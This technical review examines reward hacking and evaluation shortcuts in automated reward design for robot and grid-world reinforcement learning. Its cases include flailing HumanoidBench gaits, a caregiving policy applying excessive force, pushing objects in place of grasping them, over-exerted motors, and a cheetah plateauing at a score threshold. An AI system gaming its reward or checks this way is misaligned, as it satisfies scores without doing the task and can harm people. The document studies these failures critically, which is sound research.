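Two of the BIRD researchers also watched recordings to check whether high-scoring policies behaved as intended. They rated each policy for completion (whether it did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). Of 67 policies for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural; the robots flailed instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

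Reinforcement learning often produces strange movements, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

The scripted policies are better evidence than the ratings. The only two raters both worked on the paper, and 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible. Low-scoring policies also looked unnatural, so the nine cases do not show that a higher score leads to a worse gait. The hopping and rocking robots do show that the reference reward function rewards behaviour that is neither walking nor crawling, however the policy was produced.

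The flaw is in what the benchmark rewards, not necessarily in the physics. A robot can hop backwards without breaking any physical law, and a more accurate simulator would probably give it much the same score. The remedy is to change the reward or add a requirement about gait. Like the cheetah's cartwheel, the flailing gait is ugly but physically valid, whereas Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots depended on simulator errors.

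A more worrying case comes from Assistax, a set of simulated caregiving tasks. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate reward based on human preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats this as harmful behaviour that the reference reward failed to penalise, and does not attribute it to a simulator error. The way the simulator calculates contact could also have contributed to a brief peak in force, and replaying the policy with a shorter time step would help to settle whether it did.

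Watching the robot might not have revealed the problem, because force is hard to see. The correlation between human completion ratings and benchmark scores was 0.78 on the tabletop tasks, but 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. A low correlation can mean that the benchmark is wrong, that the raters could not see what mattered, or both.

*AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the robot did a different task. The AnyTask system generates simulated tasks for a robot arm and collects demonstrations of them to train other policies. A language model writes each task's code, including the starting arrangement, the success check and a first version of the reward. One of the system's three ways of producing demonstrations is an extended version of Eureka, which starts some training episodes with the gripper already in a feasible grasping position and phases this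 out as the success rate improves.

On pick-and-place tasks, this version of Eureka pushed objects instead of picking them up. Gong and colleagues say that it "hacks the reward system" when explaining why its demonstrations were hard for other policies to learn from, but they do not report how many times this happened. A likely explanation is that the success check uses only the first and last states of an episode, so it would pass an object that ended up in the right place whether the arm carried it or slid it there.

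In a comparison on 30 tasks of each type, the extended version solved 87% of the pick-and-place tasks and the original Eureka solved 57%. A task counted as solved if any round of any of three attempts succeeded more than 10% of the time. If pushing passed the check, some of those tasks may have been solved without picking anything up. Pushing is valid motion, so here too the fault lies in the scoring rather than in the simulator's physics.

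RoboGen uses a language model to propose robot tasks, build the scenes and write the rewards. According to Li and colleagues, one reward meant to teach a robot to fold a chair encouraged it to unfold the chair. The reward was faulty, but unlike in the earlier cases, nothing in their account suggests that a search had selected it for a high score. An outer loop that measured folding correctly would have ranked this reward near the bottom, because a policy that followed it would have failed. A manual review of 155 RoboGen tasks found 13 with faulty scenes and 6 with faulty supervision, so errors of this kind can occur without any selection. Because the rewards are code rather than neural networks, a reviewer may be able to find such mistakes by reading them.

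### Over-exerted motors and a real robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, wanted policies that would work on physical robots, where simulator errors can't inflate measured performance. They point out that Eureka implicitly assumes that policies will be used in the training simulator. A simulated motor doesn't overheat, wear out or trip a safety cut-off unless someone has programmed it to, so a policy can score higher by driving its motors too hard. A reward that penalises high torque discourages this and so gets a lower outer score. Over several rounds, selection favours rewards with no safety terms.

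DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the task description, asking the language model to include reward terms for stable and smooth motion. An engineer could instead add penalties to the finished reward, but would have to choose them by hand, and too large a penalty could produce a robot that hardly moves. With the instruction, the model can balance the terms as it writes them. However, the instruction affects only which rewards the model proposes. DrEureka still selects among them by task score in simulation, so it could select a reward that encourages unsafe motion despite the instruction.

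DrEureka then prepares the policy for differences between the simulator and the real world through domain randomisation, varying physical properties such as friction and mass during training. To find suitable ranges, it tests the policy from the reward search, changing one property at a time and recording the values at which the policy still succeeds. The language model is given these ranges, selects which properties to vary and usually sets narrower limits. It produces 16 sets of ranges, and DrEureka trains new policies with each.

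The main test was on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to walk along a 5-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second:

| Reward | Ranges used for randomisation | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Full tolerated ranges | 1.43 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within tolerated ranges | 0.98 |
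| DrEureka | Model's choice, without knowing the tolerated ranges | 0.09 |
| DrEureka | Model's choice within tolerated ranges, average of 16 sets | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | Model's choice within tolerated ranges, best of 16 sets | 1.83 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |

The top two rows are the most informative about the reward search. Neither policy was trained with randomisation, so the reward explains why one robot could walk and the other could not. The result fits the account of over-exerted motors, but it does not prove that Eureka's policy had exploited an error in the physics engine, because policies often fail on real robots due to ordinary inaccuracies in the simulator that they never learned to use.

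The choice of ranges also mattered. When the model was not given the tolerated ranges, 15 of its 16 sets of ranges led to jerky, dangerous movements, which often triggered the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues counted those trials as zero. Using the full tolerated ranges worked better, but the robot used too much force, as hip torque readings confirmed. Ma and colleagues blame the width of the ranges, especially for friction. The speeds in the middle of the table varied too much between trials to rank reliably. The best of 16 sets was selected using results from the real robot, so the average of 1.66 is a fairer comparison with the human design's 1.32.

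The same project also shows that a known simulator error need not lead to an exploit, because an error matters to a search only if using it raises the score. Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance and walk on a yoga ball in a simulator that could not accurately model a soft, bouncing ball. The policy stayed on a real ball in the laboratory for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 in simulation. These times are not directly comparable, because the real robot had a loose support strap and the simulation included extra disturbances. Still, a policy that had depended on the simulator's rigid ball would have fallen off the real one at once.

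### Searching over observations as well as rewards

A reward search normally leaves the learner's observations as they are. Jaswal and colleagues' system, LIMEN, has a language model write both a reward program and a program that turns the simulator's state into the learner's observations. Each run tries 30 pairs of programs. LIMEN keeps the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward complexity, to avoid repeatedly refining a single design. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid reward hacking.

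For the robot tasks, the outer score is stricter than a check on the final state. A four-legged robot must survive 500 steps of random shoves and stay, on average, within 10 centimetres of its starting point. A robot arm must keep its gripper, on average, within 2 centimetres of a moving target. These scores would catch a robot that falls, wanders off or is in the right place only at the end. They don't measure motor effort, and they use the simulator's positions without checking them.

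They also cannot show whether a policy depends on information that a real robot would lack. The winning observation program for the four-legged robot supplied 98 numbers, three of which gave the force of the current push. The simulator provides the exact force, whereas a physical robot would have to estimate it from its own movements. The documentation given to the model listed the push force among the available variables, so LIMEN broke no rule by using it. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on privileged information as a limitation. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on whether the designer wanted a policy for the simulator or for a robot.

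The reward for the easiest grid task, in which the agent has 80 steps to pick up a blue pyramid, shows another gap. The reward that Jaswal and colleagues print gives 10 points for picking up the pyramid and 1 point for every step on which the agent faces it, and training discounts later rewards by 1% per step. If the episode ends at the pickup and the agent reaches the pyramid with 70 steps left, picking it up at once yields about 10 points, while facing it for the remaining steps yields about 50. The agent therefore scores highest by waiting until the last moment to pick it up. Learners trained with this reward succeeded 99% of the time, but the success rate does not show whether they waited.

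To correct for designs that won by luck, Jaswal and colleagues retrained the best ones with ten random seeds instead of the three used in the search. With the same amount of training, the arm's success rate fell from 67% to 45% and the four-legged robot's from 55% to 48%. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores would produce such a drop even without any exploit. On the arm task, a search over rewards alone did better than the full search, reaching 70%, probably because the full search had produced an unnecessarily complicated observation.

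### Judging the behaviour from video

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, changed the outer score to include how the robot does the task. In one HumanoidBench task, a humanoid is supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact and push it to a target. The benchmark counts any delivery as a success, so the robot can skip these steps without exploiting a simulator error. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. Human-designed rewards also led to kicking or throwing, so the problem was not limited to automated search.

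The Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to split the instruction into subtasks. After training a policy on each candidate reward, the system records the robot, and the vision-language model gives each subtask a score from 0 to 1 with an explanation. The system selects the candidate with the highest average score. The model then uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the reward.

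On the package task, an early policy moved the box by leaning its torso against it. The model described the hands as barely touching the box and rewrote the reward so that forward movement of the box earned nothing unless both hands were in contact. The system had already reached full task success when its alignment, a rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction, was only 0.30 out of 1. A search that measured only success would have had no basis for continuing past that point, but further rounds raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

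Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka 0.47, but the agent's success rate was lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.52. Part of the gap in success may come from ruling out shortcuts such as throwing, but Lee and colleagues also describe a training problem on a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the analysis of recordings to Eureka with saved checkpoints raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so the richer feedback accounts for most of the improvement in alignment.

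This score can expose throwing, leaning and probably the pushing seen in AnyTask, if the instruction rules them out. It is less suited to detecting excessive force or motor effort, although the model receives some numerical readings with the images. The final evaluation may overlook the same things as the search, because GPT-5 judged the policies during the search and GPT-4.1, from the same company, rated the final ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found the Reward Design Agent less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, where success is hard to see, and recommends giving such judges the relevant measurements, such as speed. These would help a judge detect a robot that presses too hard or walks too slowly, unless the simulator had calculated them wrongly.

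## Reward networks and synthetic environments

Ferreira and colleagues searched over the weights of neural networks, which are hard to interpret, unlike the readable programs Eureka searched over. They evolved two kinds of network. A synthetic environment takes the learner's state and action and returns the next state and a reward, so a learner can train on it without using the real task. A reward network keeps the real task's dynamics and supplies only a reward, which either adds to the task's own reward or replaces it.

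### One round of the search

Both kinds of network come from the same outer loop, an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to copies of a network, trains a fresh agent on each copy and shifts the network towards the copies whose agents did best on the real task. For a synthetic environment, each round uses 16 copies. If the current network has weights $\psi$, copy $i$ has weights $\psi_i = \psi + \epsilon_i$, where the noise $\epsilon_i$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. Its score, $F_i$, is its agent's average return over ten test episodes, and the update is:

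$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n_p\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The formula adds up the random changes, weighting each by its score, so the network moves towards the changes that helped. Ferreira and colleagues first converted the scores to weights. Copies that did no better than the current network got a weight of zero, and the others shared a total weight of 1 in proportion to their improvement. If the current network scores 100 and only two copies beat it, with 110 and 130, their changes get weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

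The update uses only the scores and the noise, so the method works with any learning algorithm and needs no access to the agent's internals. It also means the outer loop cannot distinguish a network that trains agents to do the task from one that trains them to use an exploit with the same score.

A synthetic environment needs its own rule for when to stop training, because an agent's reward inside it may be a poor guide to its performance on the real task. Ferreira and colleagues stopped training once the agent's recent average reward had settled to within 1%. About 50 rounds of search were often enough to find a useful environment, and a full 200-round search took five to seven hours on 16 processor cores. With that much computation, they found synthetic environments for two simple tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, but not for HalfCheetah or a simulated humanoid.

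### Environments fitted to one kind of learner

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a point per step for up to 200 steps. Ferreira and colleagues evolved 40 synthetic environments using agents with fixed settings, and another 40 using agents whose learning rate, batch size and network size changed at random between training runs. All the agents used DDQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action. The researchers then trained ten new DDQN agents with random settings on each environment and compared them with agents trained on the real task.

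The environments evolved with fixed settings did worst, apparently because of overfitting. Environments evolved with varied settings trained good agents in an average of 6,818 steps, about 60% fewer than the 16,887 needed on the real task.

The count behind that saving leaves out the search itself, which uses more steps on the real task than training a single agent there would, so a synthetic environment saves steps overall only if it is reused. The two figures also come from different stopping rules. Training in a synthetic environment ended when the reward settled, while training on the real task ended when the agent's average test score passed the mark for a solved task. The new agents' settings came from the same ranges that the search had used, so the result shows tolerance to different settings within those ranges but leaves settings outside them untested.

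The environments also worked for Dueling DDQN, a close relative of DDQN, cutting its training from 12,745 steps to 6,781. Transfer was limited for TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, which trains one network to act and another to judge the actions. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that TD3 learns too differently from DDQN. The five environments that worked best for TD3 brought its agents to an average return of 187 in 6,287 steps, compared with 152 in 17,874 steps on the real task. But the researchers picked those five by testing TD3 agents on the real task, and anyone reusing the environments would have to do the same. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm must swing upwards and a return of -100 counts as solved, TD3 agents averaged -343 because many runs failed.

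*Learning Synthetic Environments for Reinforcement Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Ferreira, Nierhoff and Hutter, 2021), an earlier version of the work, suggested varying the type of agent during the search as well as its settings. *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liesen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did this, using four learning algorithms for each class of task. The resulting environments could also train agents with unfamiliar network designs, and policies optimised by an evolution strategy rather than reinforcement learning. Holding the agents' settings fixed during the search made the environments less robust, though still more forgiving than the real task. Liesen and colleagues also used up to 16 times as many copies per round, so the wider range of algorithms may not explain all of the improvement.

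Learned rewards seem to transfer more easily than whole environments. Ferreira and colleagues found their reward networks less prone to overfitting, and *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) reports transfer between different kinds of learners in small grid worlds. A reward learned with actor-critic agents also trained agents that used Q-learning, the family DDQN belongs to. It also trained agents whose controls were reversed, so that "left" moved them right, whereas policies learned in advance did badly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that their reward depends on how the state changes, not on which action the agent chose, so it still applies when the actions change meaning.

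### False dynamics that teach well

A synthetic environment does not have to resemble the task it prepares agents for. Ferreira and colleagues recorded the states and rewards that ten agents encountered while training in a synthetic CartPole environment and then on the real task. Some of the synthetic states covered a narrower range than the real ones and others a wider range, and the synthetic rewards varied much more. The agents had rarely seen the states in which they were tested, yet they averaged 199.3 out of 200.

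The researchers fed real states and actions into the network to check whether the agents' behaviour had caused the difference. The outputs still looked more like the synthetic data than the real data, which points to the network as the cause. The researchers suggest that the network steers agents towards the states that matter for learning the task.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained networks of the same design to imitate CartPole as accurately as possible, using the data recorded during the search. The imitations had an average error of about 0.0000005, but agents trained on them averaged a return of only 15.01, compared with 190.7 for agents trained on the evolved environments. This doesn't prove that accuracy makes an environment worse for training, because a network can be accurate on recorded data and badly wrong in states that the recordings rarely contain, such as those an agent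 visits early in training. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

Liesen and colleagues unintentionally moved further from the real dynamics. They also let the network choose each episode's starting state, and in most tasks more than 80% of the episodes ended after a single step. The agent saw a state, acted, received a reward and started again from a new state. Limiting every episode to one step hardly changed performance, and it removed a numerical artifact. In longer episodes, the network's outputs fed back into it and sometimes grew until they overflowed, so nearly every round of the search included candidates with undefined scores. They describe this as an instability, not as something the search gained from.

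Agents can learn to balance or run in an environment where each episode lasts only one step. Liesen and colleagues prove that every task has a one-step version whose best policies are also best in the original. In their construction, the reward for each action is the total future reward it would earn in the original task if the agent played perfectly from then on. The proof does not cover how quickly agents learn. On a pendulum task, agents learned poorly from a reward built this way from an expert's estimates, but well from the evolved reward.

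For HalfCheetah, in a physics engine called Brax, they compared agents trained for 10,000 steps in the one-step environment with agents trained for about five million steps on the task itself:

| Learning algorithm | Return after one-step environment | Return after the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,657 | 3,487 |
| SAC | 5,810 | 7,736 |
| DDPG | 6,162 | 3,263 |
| TD3 | 6,556 | 13,214 |

The best agent trained directly performed about twice as well as the best agent trained in the one-step environment. Even so, agents trained there learned to move a simulated body quickly, although nothing in that environment moves.

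False dynamics in a synthetic environment are mostly the purpose of the method, not an exploit, because the outer score comes from the real task, where those dynamics no longer apply. A CartPole agent trained in a synthetic environment keeps the pole upright in the standard simulation. By contrast, the agent that trained inside an imitation of Doom and stopped the monsters from shooting depended on the imitation being wrong. If the designer wanted the network as a model of the world, for example to predict how a cart will move, the shifted states would be errors, and the search would have had no reason to avoid them.

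The harder problem is that a synthetic environment could teach agents to exploit a flaw in the real task. If the quickest way to a high score is to use a physics-engine error that few agents would find on their own, the outer loop would favour networks that teach it, and every agent later trained on those networks might learn it. Comparing the network with real physics would not reveal this, because a network that teaches the task properly also departs from real physics. Ferreira and colleagues similarly warn in their ethics statement that networks optimised purely for efficiency or effectiveness may produce policies that reach the objective by ignoring social and moral rules, and that the design of the target task could make this worse.

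### Four reward networks and one guarantee

A reward network is easier to evolve because it leaves the dynamics alone. Ferreira and colleagues tried four forms. In each, $r$ is the task's own reward, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, $\gamma$ is the discount on later reward, and $\Phi$ is the evolved network, which gives each state a number:

| Form | Reward the agent receives | Guaranteed to keep the best policy? |
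|---|---|---|
| Additive potential | $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | Yes |
| Exclusive potential | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | No |
| Additive non-potential | $r + \Phi(s')$ | No |
| Exclusive non-potential | $\Phi(s')$ | No |

The additive potential form is the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. To see why it is safe, add up the extra reward over an episode of $T$ steps, discounting each step as usual:

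$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If $\Phi$ is zero in the final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In a task that never ends, the discount shrinks the first term to zero, with the same result. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

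Without the subtraction, the added rewards don't cancel when an agent returns to a state, so it can collect them repeatedly. For example, a corridor might have a goal that gives 10 points and ends the episode, with $\Phi$ equal to 2 in the square beside the goal and 0 everywhere else. Ignoring discounting, an agent with the additive non-potential reward collects 2 points each time it enters that square. Going straight to the goal earns 12 points in total, but an agent that steps in and out of that square has 14 points after its seventh visit and can keep collecting. With the additive potential reward, it would gain 2 points on entering and lose them on leaving.

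The exclusive potential form keeps the subtraction but drops the task's reward. The total reward then depends only on where the agent starts and on where and when the episode ends. If $\Phi$ is zero in the final state, every policy earns the same total, so the agent has no long-run reason to prefer one over another. Ferreira and colleagues found this form more likely to fail. They suggest that the search is harder without the real reward, but the cancellation of the intermediate potentials may be a second reason.

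Designers may still want to give up the guarantee, because a limited learner may never reach the best policy anyway. Singh and colleagues gave this reason, and so do Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. Their system adds a learned reward to the task's reward but adjusts the learned part only to increase the task's reward. This helped on most, but not all, of the video games and simulated robots they tried.

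The reward-network experiments support a similar conclusion. Ferreira and colleagues tested the four forms on CartPole, HalfCheetah, a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, and Cliff Walking, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a row of fatal squares. The guaranteed form was reliable but often no better than ordinary training. The additive non-potential form never failed completely and often learned faster. They liken this form to potential-based shaping without discounting, but the comparison is loose because it has no subtraction.

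In Cliff Walking, the rewards can be plotted. Averaged over 50 networks, the additive potential form gave little reward for moving up, away from the cliff, and a high reward for coming back down. This kept agents close to the edge, where the shortest path runs, and left them less of the grid to explore. The networks also gave low rewards for stepping over the edge, so the high reward for approaching it need not indicate a fault.

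### The cheetah that levelled off at 3,000

For reward networks, Ferreira and colleagues changed the outer score. They wanted fast learning, so they minimised this quantity:

$$n_{tr} + w_{sol}\cdot\max(0,\; C_{sol} - C_{fin})$$

$n_{tr}$ is the number of training steps the agent needs to solve the real task, $C_{fin}$ is its return at the end of training, and $C_{sol}$ is the return that counts as solving the task. The weight $w_{sol}$ was 100, so each point of return below the threshold was penalized as much as 100 extra training steps. The second term is zero for any return above the threshold.

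On HalfCheetah the threshold was 3,000. Two invented candidates show the consequence:

| Candidate | Steps to reach 3,000 | Return if training continues | Outer score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 |

Candidate A wins, although B's cheetah ends up running three times as well. A would still win if B needed only one more step than A to reach 3,000. But an agent that finished at 2,900 would incur a penalty of 10,000, so the search strongly rewards reaching the threshold but not exceeding it.

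The experiment turned out much like candidate A. The two non-potential forms trained good agents fastest, but their returns then levelled off at about 3,000. Ferreira and colleagues suggest the outer score may be responsible, because it gives networks no credit for improving beyond the threshold.

This is a mild evaluation shortcut. The threshold was a sensible way to define "solved", and the search found rewards that scored well under that definition. It becomes an exploit only if the designer wanted the fastest possible cheetah, in which case the outer score ranked rewards that taught agents to reach 3,000 sooner above rewards that might have taken them further. One benefit of such a threshold is that it would have given the cartwheeling cheetah no credit for its extra speed, although it would still have favoured cartwheeling if that were the quickest way to 3,000.

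The threshold explanation is plausible but not established. During the search, the HalfCheetah agents trained for at most 100 episodes, so even without a threshold the outer loop could not have favoured a reward whose benefits appeared later. A direct test would repeat the search with an outer score that keeps rising with return. Ferreira and colleagues tried such a score, the area under the learning curve, and describe the results as generally similar, but their summary covers training speed, not the plateau. Liesen and colleagues used the full return as their outer score, and three of their four algorithms passed 5,800 on HalfCheetah. This fits the threshold explanation, but they also used a different physics engine and a much larger search, and they evolved environments instead of rewards.

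When Ferreira and colleagues used some of the reward networks to train unfamiliar algorithms on Cliff Walking and CartPole, the agents first learned good policies and then got worse. The researchers say the cause is unclear and recommend stopping training early. The same outer score may help explain the decline. It counts the steps needed to solve the task, so the search would have penalized a reward network little or not at all for making the policy worse after that point.

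Ferreira and colleagues report no physics-engine exploit in these experiments. The overfitted environments and the plateau at 3,000 both concern how the search trained and scored its learners, and neither depends on an error in simulated motion.

### Balancing, kneeling and a predictable swap

Related searches also had trouble with their outer scores, although not all of these problems were exploits. When Liesen and colleagues evolved environments for walking and hopping robots, they first scored each agent over full episodes of 1,000 steps. The search quickly settled on environments in which the robots learned to balance without moving forward. Rewards for such tasks usually include a bonus for each step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still keeps collecting the bonus, while one that tries to hop falls early and misses the rest.

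To fix this, the researchers scored agents over 100 steps at first and gradually lengthened the episodes to 1,000. In a short episode, an early fall lowers the score only slightly and moving forward counts for more. The full-length score may still have been sound, since a robot that hops well should beat one that stands still. The search had become stuck because scores had to drop before hopping could develop. Backtracking had similarly removed the stumbling cheetahs before they could learn to roll.

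Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, searched a far smaller space, the three or four weights on terms such as speed, effort and staying alive in a simulated robot's standard reward. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents. They compared two outer scores, the benchmark's standard return and a simple measure of distance or height. When the task was for a humanoid to get up from the floor, selecting by standard return produced the only policy that stood up fully, but it then fell and stood up again in a loop. Selecting by height produced a robot that rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there.

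Faust and colleagues describe these as differences in style, which they noticed by watching videos. Neither robot did quite what the task's name suggests, but that is not enough to call either behavior an exploit. If the standard return rewards height throughout the episode, a robot that stayed up would have scored higher than one that kept falling, so the repeated falling looks more like poor balance than an exploit.

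Zheng and colleagues provide a borderline case. Their outer score was the task reward that an agent collected over its whole lifetime of many episodes. In some tasks this worked better than scoring single episodes, which counted useful exploration as a failure when it lowered the episode's reward. In one grid world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The reward network, which received the agent's full history, learned to penalise the agent's favourite choice a few episodes before each swap. Agents became less committed to that choice and adapted quickly when the values changed.

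Zheng and colleagues present this as useful knowledge about the environment, and it is useful if real changes also follow a schedule. But the gain may depend on the schedule being fixed, just as Ellefsen's evolved networks depended on food and poison alternating. The fixed schedule is an evaluation shortcut if the designer wants agents that can cope with change at any time. Randomly varying the interval between changes would show how much of the gain depended on it.

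## A searched reward that failed against an unseen reset action

Metoyer searched a far smaller space than Ferreira and colleagues did. Each candidate reward was a set of twelve numbers instead of a neural network, so it is possible to work out exactly what the winning one rewarded and how an agent could collect that reward without doing the task. The search worked, and the winning reward also helped on a task the search had not used, but it failed when Metoyer gave the agent a new action. Before the search began, Metoyer had posted the protocol in a public repository, including the planned comparisons and a rule for predicting what the new action would do.

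### A reward built from four needs

The design borrows from a theory of animal motivation in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), which defines reward as the fulfilment of a physiological need. Metoyer's agent has four artificial needs: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to toggle a door or box, for example by opening it. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5.

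Three numbers describe each need. The weight $w$ sets how much it counts, the relief $s$ sets how far one event lowers it, and the refill $g$ sets how much it rises at every step. At each step, need $k$ changes as follows:

$$h_k \leftarrow \text{clip}(h_k + g_k - s_k e_k,\; 0,\; 1)$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The reward is the fall in the weighted sum of squared needs:

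$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

If the needs grow during a step, a reward with positive weights is negative for that step. The agent trains on the sum of this reward and the task's own reward.

The reward that Metoyer later tested against the new action had these values:

| Need | Weight | Relief | Refill per step | Reward for first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
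| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.10 |

Every relief is above 0.5, so the first event of each kind empties its need. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles never refill, so an agent earns nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same key. The need for new views does refill, but the agent loses reward as that need grows and only regains it at the next new view.

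Over an episode, the intermediate values of $V$ cancel, much as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, leaving $V$ at the start minus $V$ at the end. All four weights are positive, so $V$ cannot fall below zero, and no behaviour can earn more than the starting value of about 0.64. The reward looks hard to abuse because finishing a task quickly earns more, almost 1.

### Two searches with equal budgets

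Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. Random search drew its candidates independently. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) drew ten at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each batch, moved and reshaped the distribution towards the candidates that scored well.

The inner loop trained each agent for about two million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of squares:

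- In DoorKey, a training task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page in MiniGrid's documentation describes this as difficult because the reward is so sparse.
- In UnlockPickup, the other training task, it must unlock a door and pick up a box in another room.
- In KeyCorridor, the held-out task, it must pick up an object behind a locked door. The key is hidden in another room, and the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page notes that the instructions give no clue to where.

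The outer score was the area under the learning curve. Metoyer recorded the agent's success rate over its last 100 episodes at 98 points during training and averaged the results, so scores ranged from 0 for an agent that never succeeded to close to 1 for one that always did. Each candidate's score was the average of six runs, with three seeds on each training task. For each search, Metoyer then trained agents with the three best candidates on ten new seeds per task and kept the candidate with the highest new score. All this took 1,560 training runs and about $22 of rented computing.

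### Gains on a task outside the search

For the final comparison, Metoyer trained agents on 20 more seeds per task. The table gives the mean area under the learning curve, with the number of seeds solved in brackets. A seed counted as solved if the agent averaged at least 90% success near the end of training.

| Reward | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
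| Task reward plus novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Selected by random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Selected after CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Hand-designed satiation reward | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

The CMA-ES reward scored 0.457 on the held-out task, where agents with only the task reward learned almost nothing. It also beat the novelty bonus and the random-search reward, as Metoyer had predicted. This is good evidence that the searched reward generalizes beyond its two training tasks, although all three tasks involve a key and a locked door.

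In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) designed the satiation reward in the last row by hand. It did much better on KeyCorridor, where, apart from new views, it rewards only picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. The searched rewards had no information about which objects mattered. Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES reward also uses up its toggle reward on the first door the agent opens, which may be the wrong one, while the satiation reward keeps drawing the agent to the locked door. The logs do not record door events, so this remains a guess. On UnlockPickup, where the satiation reward also used generic events, it did far worse than the CMA-ES reward.

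Metoyer had also predicted that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward on both training tasks, and neither prediction held up. One possible reason is that only a few choices mattered. Candidates with positive weights on pickups and toggles scored higher on average, as did candidates whose pickup and toggle needs did not refill. A random draw gets all four choices right about one time in 16, so 120 draws should include seven or eight that do. Metoyer noticed this pattern after the search and did not test the explanation.

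### The finalists on fresh seeds

The search scores had favoured CMA-ES clearly. New seeds reversed the order:

| Search | Candidate | Search score | Score on new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | -0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 | -0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | -0.179 |
| Random | 57 (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
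| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

The scores of the three CMA-ES finalists fell, as the winner's curse would predict. It would predict the same for the random-search finalists, which were also the top scorers in a noisy comparison, but their scores all rose. The change of seeds could explain both results, and Metoyer adds that the type of processor used for each run contributed noise. The study did not separate these effects.

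In the CMA-ES search, all ten candidates in a generation trained on the same seeds, and candidates 92 and 94 appear to come from the same generation, so one easy set of seeds could have raised both scores. The final comparison measured the two selected rewards a third time. Averaged over the training tasks, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.593, almost the same as on the second measurement. The random-search reward fell from 0.632 to 0.58, below its original search score, so its earlier small rise was probably luck.

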